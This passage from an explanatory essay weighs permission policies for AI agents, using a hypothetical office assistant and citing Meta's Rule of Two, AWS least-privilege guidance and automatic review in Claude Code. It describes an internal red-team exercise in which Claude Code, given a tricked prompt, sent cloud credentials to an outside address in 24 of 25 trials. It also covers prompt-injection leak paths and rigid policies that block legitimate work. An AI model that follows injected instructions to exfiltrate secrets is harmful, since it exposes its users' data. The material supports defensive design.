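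Asking the user to approve the 12 external sends, instead of refusing them, would cut the weekly cost from $60 to $12 if each approval takes $1 of the user's time. But if users caught only 13.6% of harmful sends, as in Anthropic's experiment, asking would be worth its cost only when the weekly probability of a leak that refusal could prevent is above 0.018%, and at that probability refusing would already be the better choice. With these costs, asking can be the best option only if users catch more than 20% of harmful sends, which someone who sees 12 requests a week might well do.

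### When nobody knows the probability

The thresholds are too small to check from experience. A weekly probability of 0.054% means about one leak every 36 years. If an assistant runs for a year without a leak, the weekly probability could plausibly be as high as 5.6%, about 100 times the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.054%, an organisation would need about 107 similar assistants to run for a year without a leak. Even then, a new model or a more determined attacker could change the risk.

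Estimating the probability from attack tests doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. The table applies those rates to the office assistant, using invented attack frequencies.

| Attacks in a year | Weekly leak probability | Does the narrowest repair pay? | Does removing every channel pay? |
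|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.002% | No | No |
| One attempt a month | 0.023% | Yes | No |
| 100 adaptive attempts | 0.11% | Yes | Yes |

Each answer compares the repair with doing nothing and assumes the repair stops every leak. The right decision depends on how many people will attack the assistant and how hard they'll try, which the administrator probably doesn't know. The cost of a leak is also uncertain. If it were $5 million, both thresholds would be a tenth as high. The calculation can't give a precise answer, but it's still useful for comparing repairs and finding which assumption matters most.

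### Why some organisations set absolute limits

A fixed rule avoids the need to estimate a probability for each case. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data; and
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes such as deleting records. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An agent can also switch between these arrangements during a session if the switch breaks the attack path.

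All 50 of the office assistant's inbox tasks have all three properties, so the Rule of Two would require supervision or a narrower tool for half its work. Neither the rule nor the assistant's own policy would prevent the accidental salary leak. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Supervision is probably the weakest part of the rule, given how few testers refused a dangerous command.

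An absolute prohibition removes that choice. For Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic defines a category of "hard denies" that the reviewer should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. The prohibition is weaker than removing the network connection, because a language model still has to recognise the action.

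An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why a firm boundary can be worth the lost usefulness. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer looking for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instruction.

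The best argument against absolute limits is that they also block valuable work and may lead users to switch to something less safe. Anthropic argues that more is lost by not using agents as they become more capable, and it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Even so, in April 2026 it decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could do too much damage. A prohibition makes most sense when the harm is irreversible and few legitimate tasks need the action. Banning the office assistant from sending private files to strangers meets both conditions. Banning all email would prevent the same irreversible harm, but many legitimate tasks need email.

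### Restrict first or observe first?

Under a restrict-first approach, an organisation grants an agent almost no permissions and adds more when a task shows the need. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends starting an agent's role with no permissions. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, tells students to add rules one at a time, when a permission prompt annoys them and they can say why skipping it is safe. The instructor's own settings allow every shell command except those on a list of known disasters, but the slides tell students not to copy these settings because the instructor relies on habits such as backing up all work and reviewing every change.

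The main advantage of restricting first is that errors are easier to notice. Users are likely to complain when they can't finish a task, but nobody complains about an unnecessary permission until someone misuses it. Restricting first also closes unsafe paths before the first attack. However, administrators may respond to each complaint by granting more access and never take it back. AWS warns against this and recommends checking whether the request is legitimate, then removing unused access every quarter.

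The argument for observing first is that nobody can list an agent's needs in advance. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to the problems in 130 of their 290 reports, either by allowing harm or by blocking tasks and pushing users to bypass the controls. Unsafe paths stay open when users disable the restrictions meant to close them. AWS also offers a tool that drafts policies from usage logs, so its guidance combines the two approaches.

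But the agent remains exposed while the organisation collects the log. If the office assistant had a 0.1% chance of a leak each week, four weeks of observation would carry an expected loss of about $2,000. The log may also miss rare tasks and include an attacker's requests.

The better approach probably depends on whether the organisation can undo the harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Observing first is reasonable for changes like these but much riskier for secrets. Nobody can undo a leak, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads a sensitive file.

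### Trials and temporary access

In an observe-only trial, the software records each call that a proposed policy would have refused, but lets the call proceed. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes this as an alternative to enforcement and also suggests using the records to look for misbehaving agents. For the office assistant, a two-week trial of the narrowest repair should record about 24 legitimate external sends. The administrator could check whether any went to colleagues missing from the list, and add those colleagues before enforcing the rule.

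A trial can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, and it gives no protection while it runs. An organisation can next enforce the policy on a small group and expand it if false denials stay low. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced automatic review in a similar way. OpenAI first checked its reviewer against actions that users had already approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Anthropic tested its reviewer on employees' work, offered it as an option, and then made it the default for individual and small-team plans before large organisations. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, so the user can keep working if the reviewer is too strict.

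Even a well-tested policy will sometimes block urgent work. AWS recommends granting extra permissions only for the operation that needs them and having software revoke them when the operation or session ends. It also recommends that agents' ordinary credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but an agent can leak a file in seconds, well before its credentials expire.

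An emergency grant therefore needs the same safety check as a permanent one. Suppose the office assistant has lost its outward channels and someone urgently needs to submit a supplier form. Granting h for even 15 minutes would reopen several unsafe paths, because the assistant still holds m, w and f. The administrator could instead start a new session that has only h and no memory of the old one, or have a person submit the form.
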